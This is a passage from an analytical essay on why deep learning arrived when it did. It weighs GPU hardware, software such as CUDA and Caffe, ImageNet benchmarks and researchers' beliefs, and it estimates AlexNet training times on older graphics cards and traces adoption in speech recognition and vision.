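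The proof that changed people's minds came partly from other laboratories, which needed GPUs and usable code to produce it. A sceptic who could not train a network had to rely on the Toronto team's report. This makes it hard to treat the belief that deep learning worked as an alternative to the software explanation.

Belief still mattered after the software was available. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists active at the top machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had been successful or belonged to established teams were slower to move towards deep learning. Researchers who stuck to their old topics published more papers, but after 2012 other scientists cited their work less. Established teams had more expertise to lose, and they could presumably afford a graphics card as easily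 as anyone, so a lack of equipment is unlikely to explain their slowness.

Bao and colleagues also point out that much of the old scepticism was about computing. Many researchers had dismissed deep networks as impractical to run and lacking in theoretical elegance. The first objection was reasonable on the computers of the 1990s. Researchers were slow to drop it, but it became wrong because GPUs improved.

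### Judging methods by score

Koch and Peterson explain why one contest could override so much opinion. In their history, AI researchers before the mid-1980s had no agreed way to choose between rival approaches, and each school defended its own with demonstrations on toy problems. DARPA, the US military research agency that funded much of the work, grew dissatisfied with this. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed that teams compete for the highest accuracy on data they had not seen, and then all share their methods.

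The first competition, in 1987, was in speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built from hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and by a wide margin the next, when DARPA invited five more teams.

Such competitions became known as benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: something to predict, a fixed split of the data into training and test sets, a measure of success, and a public ranking. A method gets no credit for being elegant or easy to understand. The reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper could object that a neural network taught them nothing about vision, but that objection did not affect a network's top-5 error rate.

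Koch and Peterson also looked at 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while output on rival methods stayed roughly flat. They argue that deep learning took over without any major intellectual advance, because it gained more than its rivals from large datasets and faster chips, and because researchers, who ranked work by accuracy, were bound to notice. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the community might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might not have accepted it even now.

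Benchmarks explain the speed of the field's switch to deep learning better than its timing. Computer vision had used MNIST as a public benchmark since 1993, and support vector machines won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 under much the same rules that applied to AlexNet. A contest can show that a method is better only after someone has enough computing power and skill to make it better.

### Why nobody paid for the failures

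*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* tries to explain why the evidence took so long to appear. A wiki that hosts a copy of the essay credits anonymous contributors, but the text carries the byline of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics. It ends with a link to the draft in Branwen's annual newsletter, *2019 News*.

Gwern describes a Catch-22. With the right techniques, someone could have produced an impressive neural network on a supercomputer years earlier, and that success would have justified the cost. But finding those techniques required many failed attempts on the same expensive machines, and nobody would pay for the attempts without a success to point to.

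The search for techniques that work could delay a proof by years. Let c be the cost of one serious training run, n the number of attempts needed to find those techniques, and b the most anyone will spend on a method with no record of success. Someone who already knew the techniques could prove that the method works once c falls to b. Everyone else has to wait until n × c falls to b. To use invented figures, if n is 50 and the cost of computing halves every two years, the extra wait is 2 × log₂(50), or about 11 years. Any large n gives a long period in which a proof is affordable but nobody knows how to produce it.

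Competition from other methods made the wait worse. When computers are slow and datasets small, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, even if that program gains little from faster machines. Neural networks therefore looked bad in the years when research on them needed money and recruits. Gwern thinks this changed only when hardware became so cheap that researchers could run many experiments and set records with a single GPU, because they then needed almost no funding.

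The AlexNet results closely fit this description. A single network of the standard design had an error rate of 18.2%, and the smaller one-GPU version was 1.2 points worse. If that gap held on the 2012 images, one network on one gaming card would have had an error rate of about 19.4% and still won by nearly seven points.

The IDSIA group's results are harder to reconcile with Gwern's argument. The group was setting records with single GPUs in 2010 and 2011, and by that argument these "undeniable hard results" should have been enough. But most vision researchers ignored them because they came from what they considered the wrong datasets. Gwern also treats the trap as unavoidable, which seems too strong. From the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year, with few conditions, for unproven ideas about AI. Agencies can fund a long run of failures when they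 believe in the goal, as they did for rule-based AI.

### GPT-2 in 2005

The blogger dynomight makes a similar argument about language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, was one of the first to impress the general public by writing fluent text. Dynomight estimates that training it took about 10²¹ FLOP. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At that speed, it would have needed about 41 days to do the same amount of computation.

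The world's fastest computer could have trained GPT-2 about 13 years early. Dynomight argues that nobody tried because nobody knew it would be worthwhile. The ancient Romans had no reason to build ships that could cross the Atlantic, but they would probably have learned how if they had known of an island full of gold. The Moon landing was different from language models because engineers in 1961 understood the physics and knew what success would look like. In 2000, nobody could say what a language model would cost, how long it would take to build or how good it would be.

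The division is correct, but it depends on several assumptions.

- **Computation.** Dynomight's four estimates for GPT-2 run from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the answer could be anything from 8 to 103 days.
- **Full use of the machine.** Programs that spread one network over many processors lose a lot of time moving data, as Google's cluster probably did in 2012. At a tenth of its rated speed, BlueGene/L would have needed nearly 14 months.
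- **Text.** OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from more than 8 million documents, which it selected with the help of votes on the website Reddit. One of Dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have collected this in 2005, the year Reddit started. The web probably held enough text by then, but somebody would have had to gather and filter it.
- **Methods.** The transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, dates from 2017, and several of the training techniques are also later than 2005. The 41 days cover only the final run, by people who already know what to do.

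The last assumption matters most. Fifty full-size attempts would have occupied BlueGene/L for more than five and a half years. The machine cost $290 million, and its owner had bought it for nuclear weapons research.

AlexNet is a stronger example than GPT-2 because it needed much less computation. Training it took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which BlueGene/L could have done in 28 minutes at full speed, or in under five hours at a tenth of that speed. A supercomputer centre could have spared the time for hundreds of attempts. Nobody had ImageNet's labels in 2005, but if a few people at such a centre had been convinced that large networks would work, they could have started collecting labels and testing designs. Dynomight is therefore right that conviction was scarcer than computing power at the centres with the largest machines of the time.

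In Dynomight's own history, however, that conviction came from cheaper computing. As prices fell, people could run more experiments, some of the results looked promising, and those results attracted more people, ideas and money. Dynomight adds that once a company publicly demonstrates a new ability, keeping the technical details secret does little to hold others back, because they know the investment will pay off. The 2012 demonstration required two gaming cards, which Hinton's group could buy without persuading a sceptical funder. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed.

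## Could the 2012 result have come earlier?

The GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, went on sale in November 2010, almost two years before the contest. The first version had 1.5 gigabytes of memory, and the Toronto team used a later one with 3. So the team could probably have achieved its result in 2011 with the same hardware. Whether anyone could have done so earlier depends partly on how fast the older cards were.

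### AlexNet on older cards

1. A GTX 580 can do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second. Training took about 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, so two cards offered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.
2. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counts the operations AlexNet needed. One image takes 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition. Doubling that to count both, tripling it to include the backward pass, and multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷. The published figure is 4.7 × 10¹⁷.
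3. The program therefore used about 31% of what the cards offered.
4. If a program used the same share of an older card, two of those cards would need 5.5 days × 1,581 ÷ the older card's peak speed in billions of operations a second.

OpenAI expects its estimates to be right only to within a factor of two or three. This uncertainty doesn't affect the last step, which depends solely on the ratio of the peak speeds. The 31% share is also in line with Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which reports 30 to 75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs and suggests around 30% when several GPUs work together.

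The table gives the 2004 card, the GeForce 6800 Ultra, a peak speed of 54 billion operations a second, because each of its 16 pixel pipelines could do four multiplications and four additions per tick of a 425 MHz clock. Kilgariff and Fernando, who both worked for Nvidia, claim "hundreds of gigaflops" (billions of operations a second) for the GeForce 6800 in *The GeForce 6 Series GPU Architecture*, against about 12 for a high-end CPU. Their own specifications don't support this. Adding the spare multipliers and the separate units that process the corners of shapes raises the total only to 102 billion. The table excludes these because matrix multiplication consists of multiplications paired with additions, and a program could seldom keep the other units busy. It also excludes a similar spare multiplier on the next two cards.

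| Card | Launch | Launch price | Memory | Peak, billion FLOP/s | One AlexNet run on two cards | Fifty runs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 6800 Ultra | April 2004 | $499 | 256 MB | 54 | 160 days | 22 years |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | November 2006 | $599 | 768 MB | 346 | 25 days | 3.4 years |
| GTX 280 | June 2008 | $649 | 1 GB | 622 | 14 days | 1.9 years |
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | $499 | 1.5 GB, later 3 GB | 1,581 | 5.5 days | 9 months |

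The price of the oldest card comes from Technical City's *GeForce 6800 Ultra*. The card's launch date and the figures for the 8800 GTX come from TechPowerUp, a site that catalogues graphics cards.

The first cards that CUDA could program were fast enough to train AlexNet. Two of them would have taken less than a month, and two cards from 2008 would have taken two weeks. The 2004 card was too slow for anyone who had to find out what worked by trial and error.

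### Memory

AlexNet might not have fitted in the older cards' memory. For each of its 60 million weights, the team's training method stores the weight, its derivative and a momentum term. At four bytes per number, these take up 720 megabytes. The outputs of 650,000 neurons for a batch of 128 images need another 333 megabytes, and their derivatives need the same amount. The total is about 1.4 gigabytes, not counting the extra copies that some layers need.

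Two 6800 Ultras had half a gigabyte between them, too little for the network's weights and their derivatives and momentum. Two 8800 GTXs had 1.5 gigabytes, which is very tight, but using batches of 32 images instead of 128 would have cut the memory needed to about 0.9 gigabytes. Two GTX 280s had 2 gigabytes. Memory limits therefore rule out training this network on the 2004 card and would have made it difficult on the 2006 card.

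A researcher in 2006 could have trained a good network in far less memory than AlexNet needed, had they known that most of its parameters were unnecessary. According to the AlexNet paper, each of the five convolutional layers holds no more than 1% of the parameters, so the last three layers hold at least 95%. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, did without most of those parameters and was more accurate.

### The same card with good and bad code

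The assumption that an older card would run at 31% of its peak is optimistic for anyone without Krizhevsky's skill. In *Optimization Principles and Application Performance Evaluation of a Multithreaded GPU Using CUDA*, Ryoo, Rodrigues and colleagues (2008) started with a straightforward routine for multiplying two large matrices on a GeForce 8800. It ran at 10.58 billion operations a second, or 3% of the 8800 GTX's peak. At that speed, two cards would need 257 days to train AlexNet.

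The routine was slow because it kept fetching the same numbers from the card's main memory. The remedy is to copy small square tiles of each matrix into the fast memory that a block of threads shares, and to use every number several times before replacing it. The tile size matters because the chip runs threads in groups of 32. Tiles of 4 by 4 give a block only 16 threads, which is half a group, and tiles of 12 by 12 give it 144, which doesn't divide evenly into groups. Tiles of 16 by 16 give it 256 threads, or exactly eight groups.

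Programmers who worked hard at this got much further. One tuned version reached about 117 billion operations a second on the cheaper 8800 GTS. GameSpot's *Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX Hands-On Preview* lists that card with 96 processors at 1.2 GHz, which gives a peak of 230 billion operations a second, so the tuned version reached about half the peak. At half their peak, two 8800 GTXs would train AlexNet in about 15 days.

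Whether the GPUs of 2006 were fast enough depends partly on software. The same pair of cards might have needed 15 days or 257, depending on who wrote the code. That difference, a factor of about 17, is larger than the hardware gain between 2006 and 2010, when the peak speed of Nvidia's best gaming card rose by a factor of less than five. Matrix multiplication is also the easy case, and convolutions took longer to tune.

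For the 6800 Ultra, 160 days is close to the best case. Steinkraus and colleagues found the card about 1.5 times as fast as tuned code on a Pentium 4. If the Pentium reached its peak of 12 billion operations a second, the card did 18 billion, a third of its own peak. The Pentium surely ran slower than its peak, so the card did fewer than 18 billion.

### Failed runs

A network like AlexNet takes more than one attempt to get right, so the last column of the table assumes fifty full-length runs. That number is a guess. It may be too high, because researchers can test many ideas on small networks and abandon bad runs early, but the AlexNet paper alone implies a good number of comparisons.

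A student with only one pair of cards could finish the search within a doctorate on GTX 580s, where it would take nine months, but not on 8800 GTXs, where it would take more than three years. In this case, defenders of the hardware account have a reasonable argument that GPUs became good enough only around 2010.

But separate runs can go on separate cards without exchanging data. Ten pairs of 8800 GTXs would have finished fifty runs in about four months. The cards would have cost $12,000, less than half of the $30,000 for six months of a programmer's time in the earlier example. Computers to hold them would have cost extra, but the total would still have been a modest equipment grant. A laboratory that expected large networks to work could have paid for the search in 2007, but few laboratories expected them to.

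### How much computing people used

Neural-network researchers before 2012 mostly used far less computing than their GPUs could supply. Epoch AI puts the deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues trained on a GPU in 2009 at 1.0 × 10¹⁵ operations. A network that the University of Bonn trained later that year on LabelMe, a set of annotated photographs, took 3.3 × 10¹⁵. A single GTX 280 running at the same fraction of its peak speed as AlexNet's GPUs could have done the first in an hour and a half and the second in under five hours, though the real programs were probably less efficient. AlexNet needed about 140 times as much arithmetic as the Bonn network, but two GTX 280s could have done it in two weeks at that efficiency.

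The IDSIA group ran a GTX 280 for nearly five days in 2010, so long runs were possible, but researchers often had no reason to attempt them with the small labelled datasets of the time. I take this as fairly strong evidence that GPU speed did not limit most neural-network research in 2009. It is weaker evidence about 2011, when the best groups were using the full capacity of several GPUs at once.

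In June 2007, Google published two language models that each took more computing to train than AlexNet. Epoch AI lists them at 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and Google trained them on 400 and 1,500 processors. The models were large tables of how often words follow one another, used for translation, rather than neural networks. Google paid for that much computing because it could expect better translations.

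### Newer designs on the old cards

The estimates so far assume the 2012 design. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less computing later designs need for the same accuracy. Their own copy of AlexNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet. They trained newer networks on the same images and recorded how many operations each had used when it first matched that score. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The saving doubled about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

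Newer networks save in two ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet, although each pass cost 2.6 times as much, which leaves a saving of 4.3 times. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 winner, needed 22 times fewer passes, about four instead of 90, and each pass cost half as much. Dividing the earlier estimates by these factors gives the following times on two cards:

| Design | Operations saved | GeForce 6800 Ultra | GeForce 8800 GTX | GTX 280 |
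|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | – | 160 days | 25 days | 14 days |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 times | 37 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25 times | 6 days | 1 day | 13 hours |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 44 times | 4 days | 14 hours | 8 hours |

By these figures, someone with the network designs of 2019 and two graphics cards from 2004 could have matched AlexNet in less time than the Toronto team took. The peak speed of gaming cards rose 29-fold in the six and a half years between the 6800 Ultra and the GTX 580, but seven years of better designs reduced the computation needed by a larger factor.

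The bottom rows are optimistic, though, because ShuffleNet and EfficientNet save arithmetic by breaking convolutions into many small operations, which GPUs run far below their peak speed. The GoogLeNet row is the most reliable, because its designers wanted a network that would still run as large, dense matrix multiplications.

The factor of 44 is uncertain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have cut the factor to 30. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule of sudden drops. That change often increased the measured saving two to four times. The smooth schedule is also an advance in knowledge, but it might have helped AlexNet too. They left out gains from faster kernels and less precise arithmetic, which would have raised the factor. They also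 argue that the largest savings come before a task is possible, and that the figure therefore omits AlexNet's own advance over earlier vision systems.

People could not have gained this knowledge in 2004 just by thinking harder, because finding it took fast chips. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, not the work of finding the design. EfficientNet came out of an architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many networks. OpenAI estimates that one such search, published in 2016, trained 12,800 small networks with a total of 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train AlexNet 4,000 times. Two 6800 Ultras would have needed nearly 1,800 years to run it. Some of the other ideas took little computation to test, but people still found them by training many networks on fast GPUs.

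### A network from 1989

Karpathy's re-creation of LeCun's 1989 network is a small test of what modern knowledge could achieve on very old hardware. The network, which read handwritten digits, had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training originally took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy repeated it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast, without using the laptop's GPU. A modern data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network is so small and learns from one image at a time.

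The original images seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, against 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one after another:

| Change | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| A modern measure of error for choosing among ten classes | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer way of adjusting the weights | 72 |
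| Shifting the images by up to one pixel at random | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |

After the first change, the network got every training image right, although the overall result looks like a step back. The later changes mostly stopped it from memorising those images. Together, the changes, drawn from 33 years of research, removed about 60% of the errors with the same network size and the same images. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989.

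More labels alone also reduced errors, but by less than the modern methods alone. With about seven times as many training images, the unmodified network misread 54 digits. Adding the modern methods reduced that to 24.

After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Some of the best-known later inventions matter mainly in much larger networks, including residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Hernandez and Brown credit both with part of the 44-fold saving, so someone who took these ideas back to 1989 could not have achieved the full saving on a network of 10,000 weights. Karpathy concludes that he would eventually have been stuck in 1989 without a bigger computer.

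By his figures, the Sun workstation did about 250,000 useful operations a second on this network. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken around 60,000 years, and a design 44 times as efficient would still have taken more than 1,300. Knowledge could perhaps have made up for the hardware of 2004 or 2006, but not for that of 1989, so the claim that neural networks needed faster machines is true of that period.

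### GPT-4 on gaming cards

Epoch AI estimated how large a network people could have trained on GTX 580s with an unlimited budget. It used a simulator of how thousands of GPUs share one training run, including the time they spend passing data to one another, and arrived at 10²⁶ operations in three months. Epoch AI describes this as enough for a model as big as GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023. The run would have needed 16 million cards, which would have cost around $5 billion at about $300 each.

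The simulated run keeps that many cards busy by splitting the work in three ways. It divides each batch of examples among 1,024 groups of cards. Within each group, it divides the layers into 32 successive stages and spreads each stage's matrices over 512 cards, for a total of 16.8 million cards.

Epoch AI's own records list 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, a fifth of the simulated run. A run of that size would have needed about 3.4 million cards, at a cost of $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs in the cluster that trained GPT-4 cost around $400 million. On that comparison, 11 years of progress in chips cut the cost by only a factor of 2.5, partly because data-centre GPUs sell for far more than gaming cards of similar quality.

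I wouldn't rely heavily on these figures. Epoch AI had to guess some of the inputs, such as the delay in starting each matrix multiplication and the share of peak speed that the cards could sustain. The price excludes servers, cabling and electricity, and at 244 watts each, 16 million cards would have drawn nearly 4 gigawatts. Still, like Dynomight's estimate for GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer, the result supports the conclusion that the chips existed long before anyone knew what to do with so many of them.

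### The earliest date on each assumption

| Assumption | Earliest date | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Cards, images and methods of 2012 | 2011 | GTX 580 with 3 gigabytes |
| Methods of 2012 already known, runs of two weeks acceptable | 2009 | ImageNet |
| Methods unknown, fifty runs on one pair of GTX 280s | 2011 | Search that starts with ImageNet in 2009 |
| Methods unknown, fifty runs on ten pairs of GTX 280s | Late 2009 or 2010 | The same search, in about ten weeks |
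| Methods of 2012 known, labelling starts as soon as Mechanical Turk opens | About 2008 | Two years of labelling from late 2005 |
| Methods of 2012 known, labels available at any time | 2007 | CUDA |
| Designs of 2014 to 2019 known, labels available at any time | About 2005 | First training on a GPU |

If ImageNet still appears in 2009, the 2012 result could not have come before that year, whatever GPUs or network designs were available. Even someone with EfficientNet would have had no labelled dataset large enough to train it on. More computing or better ideas could have only slightly reduced the number of labelled images needed, for instance by making more use of each one.

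I think knowing what to build still matters most. The fastest gaming card of 2010 was less than five times as fast as that of 2006. Making fifty attempts instead of one multiplies the computing by 50, while using the designs of 2019 divides it by roughly 30 to 44. A group that was sure of the result could also have had the labels sooner, by starting to pay for them in 2005. Li started two years later, for a different purpose and without any such assurance about neural networks.

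Hardware remains a reasonable explanation for the years before about 2006, when a serious search would have taken decades on a pair of GPUs. From 2007 on, slow GPUs made the work tedious and costly for a lone student, but a group willing to spend $12,000 could have worked around the problem. Between the release of ImageNet and AlexNet's win, what was missing was mostly fast convolution code, a few training methods, and people who thought it was worth running a network for two weeks.

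## Did use follow the software?

If software set the pace of adoption after 2012, use should have risen soon after each major release, mainly among the people it helped. Speech recognition does not fit this pattern, because its leading laboratories switched to deep networks between 2009 and 2012, before Caffe, TensorFlow or PyTorch existed. Most teams in the ImageNet contest switched in 2013, slightly too early to have relied on Caffe. Later adopters, such as researchers with small image collections and engineers at ordinary companies, fit the pattern better.

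### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

For decades, most speech recognisers had two main parts. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a sequence of states, each a piece of a speech sound, and a Gaussian mixture model scored how well a short slice of the recording matched each state. In 2009 researchers began to replace the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network, which read each slice together with its neighbours and gave a probability for every state. The software that searched for the most likely words could stay largely unchanged, according to Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*. A company could therefore try a neural network without rebuilding its whole system.

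The first successful system, tested on a small standard collection called TIMIT, was only slightly better than the best existing one. Microsoft then took up the method with help from George Dahl, an intern from Toronto who had experience training deep networks (Knies, 2012, *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*). The gain was much larger on recorded phone calls, where the method cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5% (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*). John Platt of Microsoft told *Communications of the ACM* that a clever new idea in speech recognition usually cut errors by 2 to 5%, so a cut of about 30% made the field take notice.

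By 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had tried deep networks on five large tasks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives the error rates, which are the share of words wrong for every task except Bing, where they are the share of sentences wrong.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Older method | Deep network | Reduction in errors |
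|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Switchboard phone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 (more for the older method) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |

The gains are smallest for broadcast news and YouTube, where the older recognisers adapted to each speaker. They do not grow steadily with the amount of training speech.

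A shortage of data doesn't explain why speech researchers switched when they did. The broadcast recordings dated from 1996 and 1997, and the phone calls in the main Switchboard test came from a 2003 evaluation. On those calls, the older method needed 2,000 hours of training speech and several extra processing steps to reach an error rate of 18.6%, about the same as the network achieved with 309 hours. Google didn't need people to label most of its recordings either. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, used an older recogniser to transcribe them and kept the transcripts with the highest confidence scores.

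Hardware explains more of the spread than software does. Jaitly and colleagues point out that neural networks lost to mixture models in the 1990s partly because mixture models needed less computation and were easy to train on many machines at once. Researchers could therefore train mixture models on more data. GPUs made up for much of this disadvantage by making deep networks 10 to 100 times faster to train.

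Training was still slow. One pass through Google's Voice Search recordings took about 321 hours on a single Tesla C2070, an Nvidia data-centre card. The team made six passes through a third of the recordings and then four through all of them, which comes to about 80 days. At a tenth to a hundredth of that speed, it would have taken between two and 22 years. Jaitly and colleagues called training time a significant hurdle to wide adoption. By 2013, Google could also spread training over a large cluster of ordinary machines with its DistBelief system, but few other organisations had such a cluster.

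An experiment on the phone calls shows that faster chips were not enough by themselves. A network with one hidden layer and about 45 million weights got 25.7% of words wrong, only slightly better than the older method's 27.4%. A network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights got 19.6% wrong. Both networks do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per example, so most of the improvement came from arranging the weights in more layers. Researchers in the 1990s could not have trained either network on so much speech, but someone with a GPU in 2009 who tried only shallow networks would have seen little reason to switch from the older method.

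The Toronto group first trained every layer of each network on unlabelled recordings. Li Deng and colleagues recall that training was too slow, even on GPUs, to find out which parts of the method mattered. Later experiments showed that this first stage was unnecessary when labelled speech was plentiful. Faster chips might have let the researchers discover this sooner.

Speech researchers took up deep learning before the popular frameworks appeared, though some used earlier packages. Jaitly, a Toronto student working at Google, and his co-authors used CUDAMat, Mnih's Python package, for all their training calculations. CUDAMat had therefore reached a large company by 2012, but through a student from the university where it began. Researchers also brought knowledge that no package contained. Li Deng and colleagues saw a major barrier in the "considerable skill and experience" needed to choose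 the learning rate, the number of layers and other settings.

Software mattered again when companies wanted to use the networks in products. A straightforward program took 1.6 seconds to recognise one second of speech, too slow to keep up with a speaker. Storing the weights in 8 bits each and using special instructions on an ordinary processor cut this to 0.21 seconds without losing accuracy, according to Hinton and colleagues. A GPU took 0.066 seconds, but a company that already owned thousands of ordinary servers no longer needed GPUs to run the recogniser.

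Microsoft put a deep network into its audio and video indexing service in June 2012, and Knies describes this as the first commercial speech product of its kind. That August, Vanhoucke (2012) announced in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that Google had followed with Jelly Bean, a new version of its Android phone software. Both products were in use before AlexNet won in October.

Even inside Google, the switch was uneven. Google Voice, a phone service that transcribes voicemail, used mixture models from its launch in 2009 and moved to neural networks only in 2015, according to *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015). Google already had the chips, the code and the evidence three years earlier, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities and engineers' time.

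The evidence from speech recognition mostly supports the hardware account, combined with new knowledge about training, and the people involved broadly agree. Vanhoucke credited larger databases, GPUs and computer clusters, and a better understanding of how to scale the algorithms. Li Deng of Microsoft Research, in slides on the field's history (2014), credited an industry looking for new methods, academic advances in deep learning and the arrival of GPU computing with CUDA. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury also included "better software engineering" in their 2013 list. But the early adopters were a leading university group and three companies with excellent programmers. We can learn little from their experience about people who could not write their own GPU code or hire someone from Toronto.

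### Vision, 2012 to 2014

The ImageNet contest shows unusually clearly when one field switched to deep learning. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts AlexNet as the only deep-learning entry in 2012, but reports that nearly all entries used deep learning by 2014. Most already did in 2013, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest.

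Error rates also fell quickly. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning top-5 error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Other teams were close behind the winners. *Deep Image* (2015) reports that the five best entries in 2014 had error rates between 6.66% and 9.51%, so even the fifth-place team beat AlexNet's 15.3%.

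The training images stayed the same between the 2012 and 2013 ImageNet contests. Suitable GPUs and Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet had been available since 2011 or earlier, and Caffe probably came out too late to help the 2013 entrants. The most important change was that AlexNet had won and its creators had published their method. This timing suggests that seeing the method work in public did more to spread deep learning than new hardware or frameworks did.

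Some vision researchers could also use GPUs before they took up neural networks. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team won the contest's first object-locating competition with a support vector machine trained on a GPU. The team could program GPUs or had found code that did, but it chose a method other than neural networks.

Software may still have affected how quickly other teams could respond to AlexNet. If each had needed to write its own convolution routines, fewer would have been ready within a year. But the code that mattered in 2013 was a research package by a member of the AlexNet team, and people had ignored it for more than a year before AlexNet won.

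### Using a network without training one

Pretrained models gave people a way to use deep learning with very little hardware. The early layers of a network for recognising images respond to edges and simple patterns, and later ones to combinations that are useful for many kinds of object. Someone who wants to recognise different objects can reuse these layers:

1. Run each new photograph through the trained network, leaving its weights alone.
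2. Stop before the final layer and save the outputs of the neurons there. In AlexNet's design, this gives 4,096 numbers per photograph.
3. Use these numbers and the new labels to train a simple classifier, such as a support vector machine.

Donahue, Jia and colleagues tested this approach at the University of California, Berkeley, in *DeCAF* (2013). They trained their own copy of AlexNet on GPUs, using an extended version of cuda-convnet. They then released the weights and a Python program that ran the network on ordinary processors. The program could process about 40 images a second on an eight-core computer.

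With 30 training images per category from Caltech 101, a support vector machine using the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet was right 86.9% of the time. The best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed kinds of image feature, reached 84.3%, and a two-layer convolutional network from 2009 reached 65.5%. The earlier methods hadn't learned anything from ImageNet, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them, but a researcher with a small collection of images mainly cares about getting the best result. The reused network also beat conventional methods at recognising scenes and distinguishing bird species.

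The eight-core computer could process all of Caltech 101 in under four minutes. Training AlexNet from scratch on the same computer would have taken about three months, with 90 passes through its training images and three times as much computation per image in each pass.

*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) reports similar results with OverFeat, another pretrained network. Simple classifiers that used its outputs competed well with highly tuned systems on a range of tasks and datasets. The paper concludes that deep learning should from then on be "the primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task".

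Pretrained models are good evidence that the later spread of deep learning did not require every user to own a GPU. They are weaker evidence that software mattered more than hardware, because the released weights were built with somebody else's GPU time, ImageNet's labels and the Toronto team's methods, and so reduced users' need for all three. Sharing worked so well because most of the work had to be done only once, and the result could be copied with almost no effort.

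Yangqing Jia, one of DeCAF's two lead authors, went on to develop Caffe, whose early users included neuroscientists and astronomers. Their fields had no contest like ImageNet, and Caffe presumably made deep learning much easier for them to try because it needed little programming. Jia and his colleagues did not count these scientists, and it is unclear how many would have managed to use deep learning without Caffe.

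### Counting users

*Engineering value* (Rock 2022), a study of the returns to AI skills, includes several measures of how deep learning spread among programmers and companies. Some rose sharply after Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015.

| Measure | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | By the end of 2015 TensorFlow had more than Theano, Caffe or the older machine-learning package scikit-learn | A star takes one click, whether or not the person ever runs the program |
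| Google searches | Searches for "deep learning" accelerated after the release | News coverage can raise searches without raising use |
| Skills on LinkedIn, a professional network | Employees of public companies listed deep-learning skills much more often from late 2015 | People describe their own skills, and job seekers have more reason to list them |
| Job advertisements | Those related to machine learning rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total between 2013 and 2020 | Employers can use a fashionable name for an old job |

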